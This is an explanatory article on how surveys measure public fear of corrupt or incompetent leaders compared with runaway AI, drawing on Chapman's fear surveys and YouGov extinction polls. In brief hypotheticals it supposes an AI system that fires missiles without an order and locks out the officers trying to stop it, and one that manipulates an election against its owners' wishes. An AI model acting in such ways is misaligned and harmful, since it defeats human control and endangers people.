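# Public concern about bad human leaders and about runaway artificial intelligence: what the surveys show

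## The two fears and how polls measure them

Pollsters have tracked public worries since the 1930s, when George Gallup devised a question that asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Bad government is a familiar answer. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that used to require human thought, is a newer one, and in recent years pollsters have often asked whether it could escape human control. Few pollsters have asked people to choose between the two worries, so most of the evidence comes from comparing answers to separate questions. This works only if the questions are alike in the ways that matter.

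Leadership failure means harm that people in power cause through incompetence or bad intent (corruption or malice). Runaway AI means an AI system that acts against human wishes and that people can no longer correct or stop. A chatbot that insults customers against its owner's wishes is not runaway AI, because the owner can switch it off.

These two fears are easy to confuse with misuse and institutional failure. Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI by people, whether rulers, criminals or companies. Institutional failure is the failure of governments, parties, regulators or companies as organisations, whoever leads them. A respondent who complains about "the government" may mean the institution and have no particular leader in mind.

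### Who is to blame

The same nuclear strike could result from incompetence, bad intent, misuse of AI or runaway AI. It is incompetence if a president mistakes a false radar alarm for an attack and launches missiles. It is bad intent if a president who is about to lose office launches them because a war would keep him in power. If an extremist group uses AI to forge signs of an incoming attack and a government launches in response, that is misuse, because people intended the harm and used AI as a tool. Only the fourth case is runaway AI, in which an AI system that runs part of the launch network fires without an order and locks out the officers who try to stop it.

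These categories overlap. A head of state who employs forgers to misuse AI is both a bad leader and a misuser of AI. A minister who connects an AI system to missiles against all advice shares the blame for what the system does, so a poll respondent who fears that scenario could honestly choose either bad leaders or runaway AI.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from earlier documents, uses a stricter scheme that sorts each risk by entity (who or what causes the harm), intent and timing. The muddled president is a human who causes harm unintentionally, while the cynical president and the forgers are humans who cause it intentionally. Telling the cynical president from the forgers requires a further question about the tool. The compilers could not always apply the scheme, because 136 of the 1,725 risks came with too little information. Specialists wrote the descriptions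 of those risks, and a survey item of four or five words usually gives the reader less information.

*Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) reproduces the questionnaire from Chapman University's survey of American fears. One item names only an event ("the collapse of the electrical grid"), another only a culprit ("corrupt government officials") and a third both ("Russia using nuclear weapons"). A person who is very afraid of a grid collapse may be picturing a storm, hackers, a negligent utility or a rogue machine, and the percentage does not show which. Pollsters can write more specific items. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, they asked separately about AI models that act on their own and about people who use the models to hurt others.

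Even a precisely worded question may measure only part of a fear. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) separated questions about loss of control from questions about responsibility for harm. One question about loss of control asked whether people agreed that humans may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. This covers only the "cannot stop it" half of runaway AI. It also measures belief rather than fear, since a person could agree without being worried.

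### Three ways to ask

In a rating question, respondents say how afraid or concerned they are about one item at a time. The Chapman scale runs from "very afraid" through "afraid" and "slightly afraid" to "not afraid". Respondents can use the same answer as often as they like, so a nervous person can be "very afraid" of everything, and someone who is bored can pick one answer throughout without reading the items. Pollsters call the second habit straight-lining and check for it.

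With a closed list, respondents must choose among answers the pollster supplies. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviews experiments in which people mostly ignored the chance to volunteer an answer of their own, even when their best answer was not on the list. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, asked voters which issue had mattered most, giving some a list of five issues and others no list. The economy was on the list, and 58% of those who heard it chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who had no list. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who had no list.

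Labels also affect answers. In January 2002 Pew asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% said foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it. There is no reason to expect the same answers about "politicians" as about "corrupt politicians", or about "AI" as about "AI that nobody can switch off".

An open question lets people answer in their own words, which researchers sort into categories afterwards. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found by experiment that, on balance, these answers reflect people's important concerns. The experiment tested an old suspicion that they record whatever comes to mind first.

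But the wording of an open question can still greatly affect the answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, gave random groups of Americans different versions of Gallup's question. Asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% the economy or unemployment. Asked which problem would be the most serious for the world in the future if nothing were done to stop it, 25% named global warming or the environment and 10% the economy or unemployment. The share naming government or politics hardly differed, at 7% under the first wording and 5% under the second. Runaway AI is probably more like global warming than politics in this respect, since most people would see it as a future danger to the world. The traditional wording would therefore tend to understate concern about it.

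An invented example shows how much the form of a question alone can change a result. Ten people answer all three kinds of question. Five are very afraid of runaway AI and afraid of bad or incompetent leaders, but think mostly about the price of food. Three are very afraid of bad or incompetent leaders and afraid of runaway AI, and they talk about such leaders constantly. The other two are slightly afraid of both and care most about climate change.

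| Question | Bad or incompetent leaders | Runaway AI | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: "afraid" or "very afraid" | 8 | 8 | not asked |
| Rating: "very afraid" only | 3 | 5 | not asked |
| Closed list: greatest danger | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Open question: most important problem today | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Which fear ranks higher depends on how pollsters ask the question and count the answers, even when opinions stay the same. When respondents rate each fear, the two tie, but AI leads if pollsters count only the highest rating. AI also leads when respondents choose from a fixed list. When they answer in their own words, AI drops out of the results.

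### Concern, likelihood and salience

Some of that disagreement is because the questions measure different things. Concern is how much a danger troubles someone. Judged likelihood is how likely they think it is. Salience is how much an issue matters compared with other issues, such as when they vote. For example, a person can dread a nuclear launch, think it very unlikely, and choose a candidate based on housing costs.

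In an April 2023 poll on ways humanity might end, the online polling company YouGov asked about both likelihood and concern. Sixty-two percent of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Perhaps some believers expect this to happen but don't fear it.

Early in the same poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general. Later in the poll, 66% were that concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone who worries about extinction by nuclear weapons is worrying about extinction. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader claim that contains it. The same tendency favors a vivid survey item, such as AI wiping out humanity,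 over a vague one, such as "bad leadership".

Pollsters usually measure salience with a list of issues or an open question, and the results vary with the procedure. In YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, respondents used to rate the importance of each issue and then choose among those they had rated equally. Since June 2025, they have seen all the issues at once. A jump in the trend line at that date could come from the new procedure.

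### Who answers

Most current surveys use online panels, groups of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires regularly. A probability panel recruits people at random, typically by writing to home addresses drawn from postal records. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up through advertisements or reward sites, or on their own initiative. The pollster then weights the volunteers' answers, counting some more heavily than others, until the sample resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education.

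Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels with 28 official benchmarks, using 2021 surveys of 29,937 American adults. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the extra error seemed to come from people who say yes whatever the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Surveys of fear seem especially prone to this error, because a person who agrees to everything is counted as afraid of everything. The opt-in samples were least accurate for Hispanic adults and adults under 30, with average errors of about 11 points for each group, so a striking result about young people and AI from such a sample needs a second source.

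Probability panels are also skewed, because people invited at random still choose whether to join. All three of Pew's panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. They include too many people who follow politics, and those people may also have stronger feelings about politicians. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) argues that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which conducts both kinds of survey, so they have a stake in the answer. Pew's measurements clearly favour random recruitment, but they date from before chatbots could fill in a questionnaire convincingly.

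The share of online survey responses written with AI seems to depend on the supplier. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human had probably not written. At a 13th company, about 16% of 400 responses did. The survey company Prolific built the detector and paid for the study.

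### The margin of error

Two random samples of the same population will give slightly different percentages. The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that allows for this, usually at 95% confidence:

margin = 1.96 · √(d · p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 makes the range wide enough to cover the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. The design effect, d, accounts for the precision lost to weighting. Rapoport and colleagues compute it as n·Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each respondent's weight. It is 1 if everybody counts equally, and 1.25 if half the sample counts for 0.5 each and half for 1.5.

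Suppose 1,200 people take a survey with a design effect of 1.5, and 40% say they are very afraid of runaway AI. With p = 0.4, p(1 − p) is 0.24. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.36, dividing by 1,200 gives 0.0003, and the square root of that is about 0.0173. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points, so the range runs from 36.6% to 43.4%. Leaving out the design effect would give a margin of 2.8 points, which is too small.

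When respondents choose one answer from a closed list, the gap between two answers has a larger margin of error than either share alone, because each person who switches from one answer to the other changes the gap by two people. For shares p₁ and p₂, the margin on the gap is 1.96 · √(d · (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n). If 30% of the same 1,200 people pick bad leaders and 25% pick runaway AI, the margin is 5.1 points, so the five-point lead could be due to chance.

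These calculations assume random selection. Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* explains that for samples of volunteers, known as opt-in samples, the margin has to rest on a model of what other samples might have looked like. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, as calling a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample misleading. Many firms publish one anyway, as YouGov did for its April 2023 poll. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) states that a poll has no measurable overall margin of error, because the formula does not capture errors from other sources, such as badly written questions.

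### Why percentages from different surveys do not line up

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. In October, 42% called AI good for society in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The polls asked different questions, so the difference between these figures does not mean that goodwill towards AI quadrupled over the summer. Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life and offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. The October poll asked people to judge AI's effect on society, and "good" and "bad" together account for 99% of answers.

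*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five such surveys. The shares varied with the wording, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. Agreement across differently worded questions is good evidence about the direction of opinion, but it does not help much with ranking fears. Suppose 60% of respondents in one survey say they are afraid of corrupt officials, and 30% in another pick AI from a list of dangers. This does not show that twice as many people fear corrupt officials as fear AI, because the first survey asked about officials on their own, while the second made respondents choose among several dangers.

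Earlier questions can also affect how people answer later ones. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going when they had just been asked about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they had not. That ten-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between fears that newspapers report.

The best way to compare the two fears is to have the same people rate both dangers on the same scale in the same survey, with the items in random order. The items also have to describe the right dangers. A survey that pairs "corrupt officials" with "AI taking jobs" has no question about runaway AI, even if it is otherwise well designed.

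## Corrupt officials and AI in the Chapman Survey of American Fears

Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans about their fears almost every year since 2014. The survey asks about dozens of possible fears, from sharks to financial collapse, and has included corrupt officials and some form of AI or automation often enough to compare them. The same people rate both on the same scale, but the wording of the AI items limits the comparison. Most of them are about jobs, elections and the economy, and a person can fear for all three without fearing runaway AI.

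### How Chapman measures fear

Chapman University writes the questions and pays a research company to run the survey. According to the university's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025), GfK collected the data for the first three waves and SSRS took over in 2017. Chapman skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and ran the next wave in January 2021. The samples had about 1,500 people in 2015 and 2016 and now have 1,000 to 1,200.

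SSRS uses a probability panel. For the 2025 wave, it invited 1,999 panel members, of whom 1,021 finished the questionnaire, and excluded six of those for poor-quality answers. Rapoport and colleagues put the overall response rate at 2%, which also counts people who never joined the panel. SSRS weights the answers by party, religion, education and other characteristics, but it has no official benchmark for how anxious people are in general. If anxious people are more or less likely than others to answer surveys, weighting will not fully correct for it.

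The score for each fear is the share of people who are "afraid" or "very afraid", so anyone who is only "slightly afraid" counts as unafraid. The World Economic Forum's *This is what Americans are afraid of most* (2017) pointed out that respondents do not rate their fears against each other. "America's top fear" is the fear that the most people share, and it may not be anyone's greatest fear.

The ranking of fears can depend on how they are scored. In Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015), corruption leads the list of individual fears by 13 points. The report also averages the ratings within each broad topic, on a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), and there technology scores 2.07 and government 2.06. Neither average is a good measure of fear about AI or corruption, since the technology group includes cyber-terrorism and the government group includes gun control.

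The order of the questions may matter too. In 2025, respondents first reported their party, their votes in the last two presidential elections and how often they watched Fox News or CNN. They then answered the AI item on a screen of technology fears, and the item on corrupt officials several screens later, alongside government drones and gun restrictions. SSRS shuffled the items within each of these groups, but AI always came before corruption. The election questions could make people think about politicians, much as Pew's question about President Bush made people gloomier about the country. If so, they probably raised the score for corrupt officials more than for AI.

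### Corrupt officials, first since 2015

Corrupt government officials have been the top fear in all eleven surveys since 2015, when 58.0% of respondents were afraid of them. The share rose from 60.6% in Chapman University (2016) to 74.5% in Chapman University (2017), the largest jump in the series. Chapman attributed the new list of fears to unrest and uncertainty after Donald Trump's election.

Other explanations are possible, because SSRS had just replaced GfK and Chapman published the 2017 figures unweighted. Several fears with no political content fell, including reptiles (from 33.2% to 23.6%) and public speaking (from 25.9% to 20.0%), so the new respondents were not simply more nervous. Fear of air pollution more than doubled. This pattern fits Chapman's explanation, but it would also fit a sample with too many people who follow politics, an imbalance that weighting is partly meant to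 correct.

The rise lasted, whatever caused it. The figure was 73.6% in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2018* (2018) and 77.2% in its *America's Top Fears 2019* (2019), and it peaked at 79.6% in January 2021, the month of the attack on the US Capitol. It fell to 62.1% in 2022 and 60.1% in 2023, rose to 65.2% in 2024 and 69.1% in 2025, and fell to 61.1% in 2026.

The latest fall, 8.0 points between 2025 and 2026, is too large to be chance. The margins of error are about 3.3 points for 2025 and 3.7 for 2026. Because the two waves sampled different people, the margin of error for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 5.0 points.

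Party makes little difference to whether Americans fear corrupt officials. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024 Key Findings* (2024) reports that a majority was afraid of corrupt officials in every group it examined, whether by race, gender, education, income, ideology or party. The most left-leaning and the most right-leaning respondents were the most afraid. Chapman's researchers add that party supporters see corruption as mainly the other side's problem, so these two groups were probably afraid of different people. That may be why corrupt officials have remained the top fear under Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again, since each side can change which officials it fears when the presidency changes hands.

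### The AI items, from robots to elections

Chapman asked about AI as early as 2015, although Popular Science reported that 2026 was the first year it did so. The 2015 list has four items on AI and robots: "Robots Replacing Workforce" (28.9%), "Trusting Artificial Intelligence to do work" (25.8%), "Robots" (23.9%) and "Artificial Intelligence" (22.2%). Good Morning America covered three of them at the time. About as many people feared AI as feared dying, and well over twice as many feared corruption.

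"Artificial Intelligence" is the closest item in these lists to a question about runaway AI, but it isn't very close, because a respondent in 2015 could have been thinking of a killer robot in a film or an irritating telephone menu. The question itself may have been more specific, since Chapman shortened some of its labels. For example, the fear called "Corruption of Government Officials" in its top ten is just "Corruption" in the full list.

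Three of the four items had disappeared by 2016, although Chapman's description of its technology questions still mentioned AI and robots. The remaining question, about "computers replacing people in the workforce", was at 16.6%, 12 points below the figure for robots a year earlier. This drop does not show that people find robots scarier than computers, because fear of cyber-terrorism fell 14 points in the same year and fear of corporate data tracking fell 16, and neither of those questions had switched from robots to computers.

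The wording changed again a few years later. In Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2022* (2022), 27.6% were afraid of computers replacing people, and in its *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024), 46.8% were afraid of AI doing so. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so some of the 19-point rise is probably a real increase in fear. Fear of "technology I don't understand" rose by less than four points over the same period, which suggests that any such increase was specific to AI. Measuring how much of the rise came from the word "AI" would require testing each wording on a random half of the same sample.

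This trend is easy to miss because Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025), which sets the two years side by side, leaves the 2024 figure for AI and jobs blank. It also omits the 2024 figure for the collapse of the electrical grid. Both items were on the 2024 list, so the most likely cause is a failure to match up the labels. The AI figure for 2025 was 49.2%, up 2.4 points from 2024, but the margin of error on the change is about 5.4 points, so there may have been no rise.

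Fear of being unemployed is a poor check on these figures. It went from 43.9% in 2022 to 30.1% in 2024 and back to 44.6% in 2025. Fear of being unable to pay off college debt moved the same way, from 43.0% to 22.2% to 43.1%. In 2025 both questions offered the answer "doesn't apply to me", and Chapman probably left the people who chose it out of its percentages in some years and not in others. The AI question did not offer this answer in 2025.

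In 2026, AI entered the top ten for the first time. KPQ's *AI Just Cracked America's Top 10 Fears (My Local Ones Differ)* (2026) lists "artificial intelligence harming the political process" third, at 51.9%, and "artificial intelligence hurting the economy" seventh, at 49.7%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* mentions three more AI fears in the top 25: harm to the environment, replacing humans at work and harm to personal relationships. None of the five is about losing control of AI. If Chapman asked about that, the percentage was no higher than the 47.3% for the tenth-ranked fear, a terrorist attack.

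The figures don't show a sudden surge in fear of AI, although headlines about its arrival in the top ten give that impression. AI replacing people at work was outside the top ten in 2026, so it scored no more than 47.3%, slightly below its 2025 level. The two AI fears in the top ten were new to the list, and they could enter it with lower scores because other fears had fallen. In Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025), the tenth-placed fear scored 52.7%. AI harming politics, which scored 51.9% in 2026, would have come 13th in 2025.

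The table compares corrupt officials with the highest-scoring item on AI or automation, for the years in which Chapman's lists give both.

| Year | Corrupt officials (%) | Highest item on AI or automation (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58.0 | Robots replacing workforce: 28.9 | 29.1 |
| 2016 | 60.6 | Computers replacing people: 16.6 | 44.0 |
| 2017 | 74.5 | Computers replacing people: 25.3 | 49.2 |
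| 2018 | 73.6 | Computers replacing people: 30.7 | 42.9 |
| 2022 | 62.1 | Computers replacing people: 27.6 | 34.5 |
| 2024 | 65.2 | AI replacing people: 46.8 | 18.4 |
| 2025 | 69.1 | AI replacing people: 49.2 | 19.9 |
| 2026 | 61.1 | AI harming the political process: 51.9 | 9.2 |

The gap between fear of corrupt officials and fear of AI halved between 2025 and 2026, but the AI item in the last row is different. For AI and jobs, the gap was still at least 13.8 points in 2026, and it narrowed because fear of corrupt officials fell.

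### How firm the 2026 lead is

Chapman surveyed just over 1,200 people in spring 2026 and published a margin of error of 3.79 percentage points. That margin implies a design effect (the allowance for weighting) of about 1.8, calculated as 1,200 × (0.0379 / 1.96)² / 0.25. The design effect was 1.35 in 2025, and Rapoport and colleagues report 1.69 for 2024. The 2026 survey had more respondents than either of those surveys but was no more precise than the 2025 one.

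The published margin applies to a single percentage. To find out whether corrupt officials really led AI and politics, we need the margin on the difference between two items that the same people rated. People who are afraid of both, or of neither, add nothing to the difference. It depends only on b, the share afraid of corrupt officials but not of AI harming politics, and c, the share afraid of AI harming politics but not of corrupt officials. The formula is the one for two answers on a closed list, with b and c as the two shares:

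margin = 1.96 · √(d · (b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

The share of respondents afraid only of corrupt officials (b) minus the share afraid only of AI harming politics (c) equals the lead, here 0.092, however much the two fears overlap. The top-ten list does not give b and c separately, but it does limit their possible values. The two percentages add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents must be afraid of both. The overlap is largest if everyone who is afraid of AI harming politics is also afraid of corrupt officials, in which case c is zero.

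| Overlap between the two fears | Afraid of both (%) | b (%) | c (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 13.0 | 48.1 | 38.9 | 7.0 |
| No connection | 31.7 | 29.4 | 20.2 | 5.3 |
| As large as possible | 51.9 | 9.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The 9.2-point lead exceeds the margin of error in every row, so sampling error does not explain it. The true margin of error is probably below 5.3 points, because people who fear one thing tend to fear others.

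Corrupt officials ranked first, but their lead was less certain than the headlines suggest. They were 3.1 points ahead of US involvement in another world war, which came second at 58.0% (Popular Science prints 51.9%, apparently by mistake). If the two fears are unrelated, the margin of error on that lead is 5.3 points. The lead would exceed its margin of error only if at least about 88% of the people afraid of a world war were also afraid of corrupt officials. The ten earlier surveys in which corruption ranked first are better evidence that it is the top fear than this survey is.

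Popular Science calls the order from third to tenth a toss-up, which is about right. AI harming politics ranked above a loved one's serious illness by only 0.1 percentage points, and adjacent fears in that range differ by at most 1.2 points. Even the 4.6-point gap between third and tenth could be due to chance, unless roughly two thirds of those afraid of a terrorist attack were also afraid of AI harming politics. It is therefore safer to say that about half of Americans are afraid of what AI will do to politics than that AI is their third-greatest fear.

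### What people were afraid of

The item doesn't cover honest officials who are bad at their jobs, because a corrupt official acts in bad faith. Chapman's 2024 researchers found that respondents understood corruption as something closer to the undue influence of powerful interests than to a narrow legal definition, such as payments for favours. Steven Pfaff, a sociologist on the Chapman team, similarly explains in Chapman University (2025) that people think money has distorted politics. By that account, many of the 61.1% are describing institutional failure, not only crooked individuals.

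In 2024, Chapman asked about fear of the outcome of the next presidential election. This was its closest item to a fear of bad leaders of every kind, since a voter could fear a candidate for being corrupt, incompetent or both. It found that 51.7% were afraid, with little difference between Republicans (50.4%), independents (54%) and Democrats (56%). That was 4.9 points more than the share afraid of AI replacing people at work, a gap within the 5.7-point margin of error that applies if the two fears are unconnected. The item is a rough measure, because fear of an election result can also be fear of riots afterwards. Even so, the large lead for "corrupt government officials" that year did not extend to this differently worded item about who governs.

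The item "AI harming the political process" is even harder to interpret. Someone who pictures a senator's staff faking a video of an opponent is afraid of misuse, and could truthfully report a fear of corrupt officials for the same reason. Someone who pictures a chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date is afraid of a faulty product. Only a respondent who pictures an AI system manipulating an election against its owners' wishes, with nobody able to stop it, is afraid of runaway AI, but Chapman counts all three alike. The item on the economy has the same weakness, since a respondent may be picturing an employer who replaces staff with software and fully controls that software. The 9.2-point lead is a real difference between responses to two phrases, but it is very weak evidence about whether Americans fear bad leaders more than runaway AI.

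A fear rating also combines two judgements. Christopher Bader, who helped to create the survey, explained in Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) that people consider both how horrible something would be and how likely it is to happen to them. Corruption seems likely because most people believe it is happening already. If runaway AI seems less likely, it would have to seem more horrible to get the same rating. Chapman's scale cannot show how much each judgement contributes to an answer.

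General distrust may also raise the score for corruption. In 2025, Chapman asked whether the government was concealing what it knew about "the South Dakota crash", an event the researchers had made up, and 43% agreed. Bader took this as a sign of how distrustful Americans are. Distrust may explain part of the result, but the question offered two ways to agree, two ways to disagree and no "don't know", so people who had never heard of the crash had to guess or skip the question. The fear items have no "don't know" either, so someone with no view on AI and the economy must pick a level of fear or leave the item blank.

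In 2026, people who used AI a lot worried about it less, according to Marketplace. David Brancaccio, who covered the survey there, could not tell from the data whether using AI leads people to trust it or whether heavy users were optimists to begin with. Another possibility is that people who fear AI avoid using it.

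## Nuclear war, AI and other causes on lists of how humanity might end

Polls about human extinction measure concern about runaway AI more directly than Chapman's items on jobs and elections do, because an AI system that killed everyone would presumably have escaped its owners' control. A few respondents may instead picture a fanatic who built it to kill everyone, which would be misuse. The polls are weaker on concern about bad leaders. Pollsters have listed nuclear war, asteroids, dying bees and zombies as ways humanity might end, but not bad leaders.

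### Choosing from a list

In a series of polls that began in Britain, YouGov asks people to choose up to three causes they think are most likely to bring about human extinction. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause...* reports that in 2016, 38% of Britons chose nuclear war, 31% climate change, 27% a pandemic and 26% a meteor strike. Only 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". In January 2022, 7% chose AI, the same share as chose solar flares and less than half the 16% who chose the bees dying out (YouGov, 2022).

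AI then rose to 17% in the poll described in YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase...* (2023). No other cause had gained in the previous 15 months. Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (2023) dates the poll to May 31 and June 1, 2023.

| Poll | Nuclear war (%) | Climate change (%) | AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | 38 | 31 | 5 |
| Britain, January 2022 | 43 | 42 | 7 |
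| Britain, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 61 | 41 | 7 |
| Britain, 2023 | 55 | 38 | 17 |
| United States, August 2025 | 55 | 34 | 16 |

The 2023 poll was taken just after the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers covered the statement heavily, so the poll could have reflected a brief scare. That seems less likely because 16% still chose AI when YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens the same question two years later, though Britons may have become less worried since 2023.

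AI came fifth of the eleven named causes in the American poll, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and just ahead of a volcano or tsunami (15%). The published margin of error of 3.8 points implies a margin of at most 4.7 points on the gap between AI and the asteroid. The gap is larger than that, so AI's lower rank is not just sampling error, but AI and the volcano or tsunami could easily swap places.

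The limit of three choices does not fully explain AI's low score. The shares for all the causes, including "other", add up to 208%, and 10% of respondents said they didn't know. The remaining 90% therefore chose about 2.3 causes each on average, so many of them could have added AI without giving up another choice but did not.

People can rank AI low on the list and still take the danger seriously. In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, nearly four times the share who put AI among the likeliest causes of extinction. YouGov puts support for such plans at 27% in 2016. People answered this question separately for each threat, so they could support a plan for AI and plans for other threats too. In January 2022, for example, 72% wanted a plan for the bees.

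Respondents can choose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction without worrying about it. In the same January poll, 79% of Britons thought an extinction event in their lifetime was unlikely, and 23% thought humans would never die out.

### Only one answer

Far fewer people choose AI when they can pick only one cause. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the single most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 42% would choose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI.

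The estimates come from 2,444 people recruited through Prolific, whose users volunteer for online studies. The researchers modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other characteristics, then used the model to predict the answers of a population with the same mix of people as the United States. A second weighting method, which also accounted for how often people use the internet, gave much the same results.

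Nuclear war's share in Rethink Priorities' poll was about a quarter lower than in YouGov's 2025 American poll, while AI's share was three quarters lower. Some of the difference may be due to the 28 months between the polls, or to Rethink Priorities' shorter list. Another possible explanation, which one of the researchers raised in the comments under the report, is that most people who choose AI would put another cause first. If AI were many people's second choice, it could rank high when people rated every cause but low when they could give only one answer.

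The share of people who choose AI also depends on the other causes on the list. In the 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. The six-point gap on AI could be chance, but Rethink Priorities found a gap in the same direction (3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans). It suggested that some Republicans chose AI because they had ruled out climate change. If so, AI's share could fall if more Republicans came to choose climate change, even if they were just as worried about AI as before.

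### Nuclear war as a stand-in for bad leaders

Nuclear war could arguably be counted as a failure of leadership, because someone in power normally has to order a launch. If it is counted that way, Americans in August 2025 were more than three times as likely to name leadership failure as AI.

In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war from a list of ways humanity might end. When YouGov asked again after Russia had invaded Ukraine, 61% did. The world's stock of warheads had hardly changed, and YouGov links the rise to the nuclear threat posed by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. The percentages for other causes stayed about the same, so Britons had not just become more pessimistic about everything.

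The effect seems to have lasted. Christine Shawcroft reports in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* that in January 2025 about two thirds of Britons chose nuclear war. She is vice chair of the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which has an interest in the result.

However, the jump in 2022 would also have happened if people had noticed that nuclear war had become more likely, whoever was to blame. Some may have feared an accident during a crisis, and others may have blamed the weapons more than the people in charge of them. YouGov may have encouraged respondents to focus on the weapons. Just before showing the list in January 2022, it asked whether extinction was more likely to result from technology, such as AI or nuclear weaponry, or from an environmental cause; 27% chose technology and 51% chose the environment. But YouGov chose to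 group nuclear weapons with AI, and respondents may not think of nuclear war as a technological threat.

YouGov's American poll of April 2023 is a partial check, because it asked about nuclear weapons and world war separately. For each, 66% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, so fear of war does not depend on the question mentioning a weapon. But this doesn't settle much, because few people can imagine a world war that kills everybody without nuclear weapons.

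Party differences are more informative. In August 2025, when Donald Trump was president, 56% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans chose nuclear war. If Americans were mainly thinking of their own president, Democrats should have chosen it far more often. They may have had foreign rulers in mind, or no rulers at all. (Rethink Priorities did find that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose nuclear war, but its respondents had only one choice, and many Democrats used it on climate change.)

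The behaviour of rulers probably affects how many people choose nuclear war, but that number is a poor measure of how many fear bad rulers. It could be too low as well as too high, since someone who chose climate change or a pandemic may blame politicians for failing to prevent it. Pollsters could learn more by asking people who choose nuclear war how they expect it to start.

### Rating every cause

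In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans to rate nine possible causes of human extinction one at a time, and they expressed much more concern about AI than people do when asked to choose from a list.

| Cause | At least somewhat concerned (%) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 |
| World war | 66 |
| A pandemic | 53 |
| Climate change | 52 |
| AI | 46 |
| An act of God | 42 |
| An asteroid | 37 |
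| A global inability to have children | 31 |
| An alien invasion | 25 |

One respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. A quarter were concerned that aliens would end the human race, yet only 2% chose aliens from the list in 2025. The 46% for AI probably includes some people who would say they are concerned about almost anything, so the ranking is more useful than the percentage.

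The ranking changes when respondents judge likelihood instead. AI drops from fifth to seventh, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while an act of God rises from sixth to third. Nuclear weapons and world war rank first and second on both measures. In this survey, at least, the fears used here as proxies for human failure lead AI by about 20 points among the same respondents and on the same scale.

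### Changing the questions around

YouGov designed this poll partly to answer criticism of one it had run earlier that month. In the earlier poll of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. But people had first answered one question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another quoting technology leaders on "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics could reasonably suspect that these questions had frightened people.

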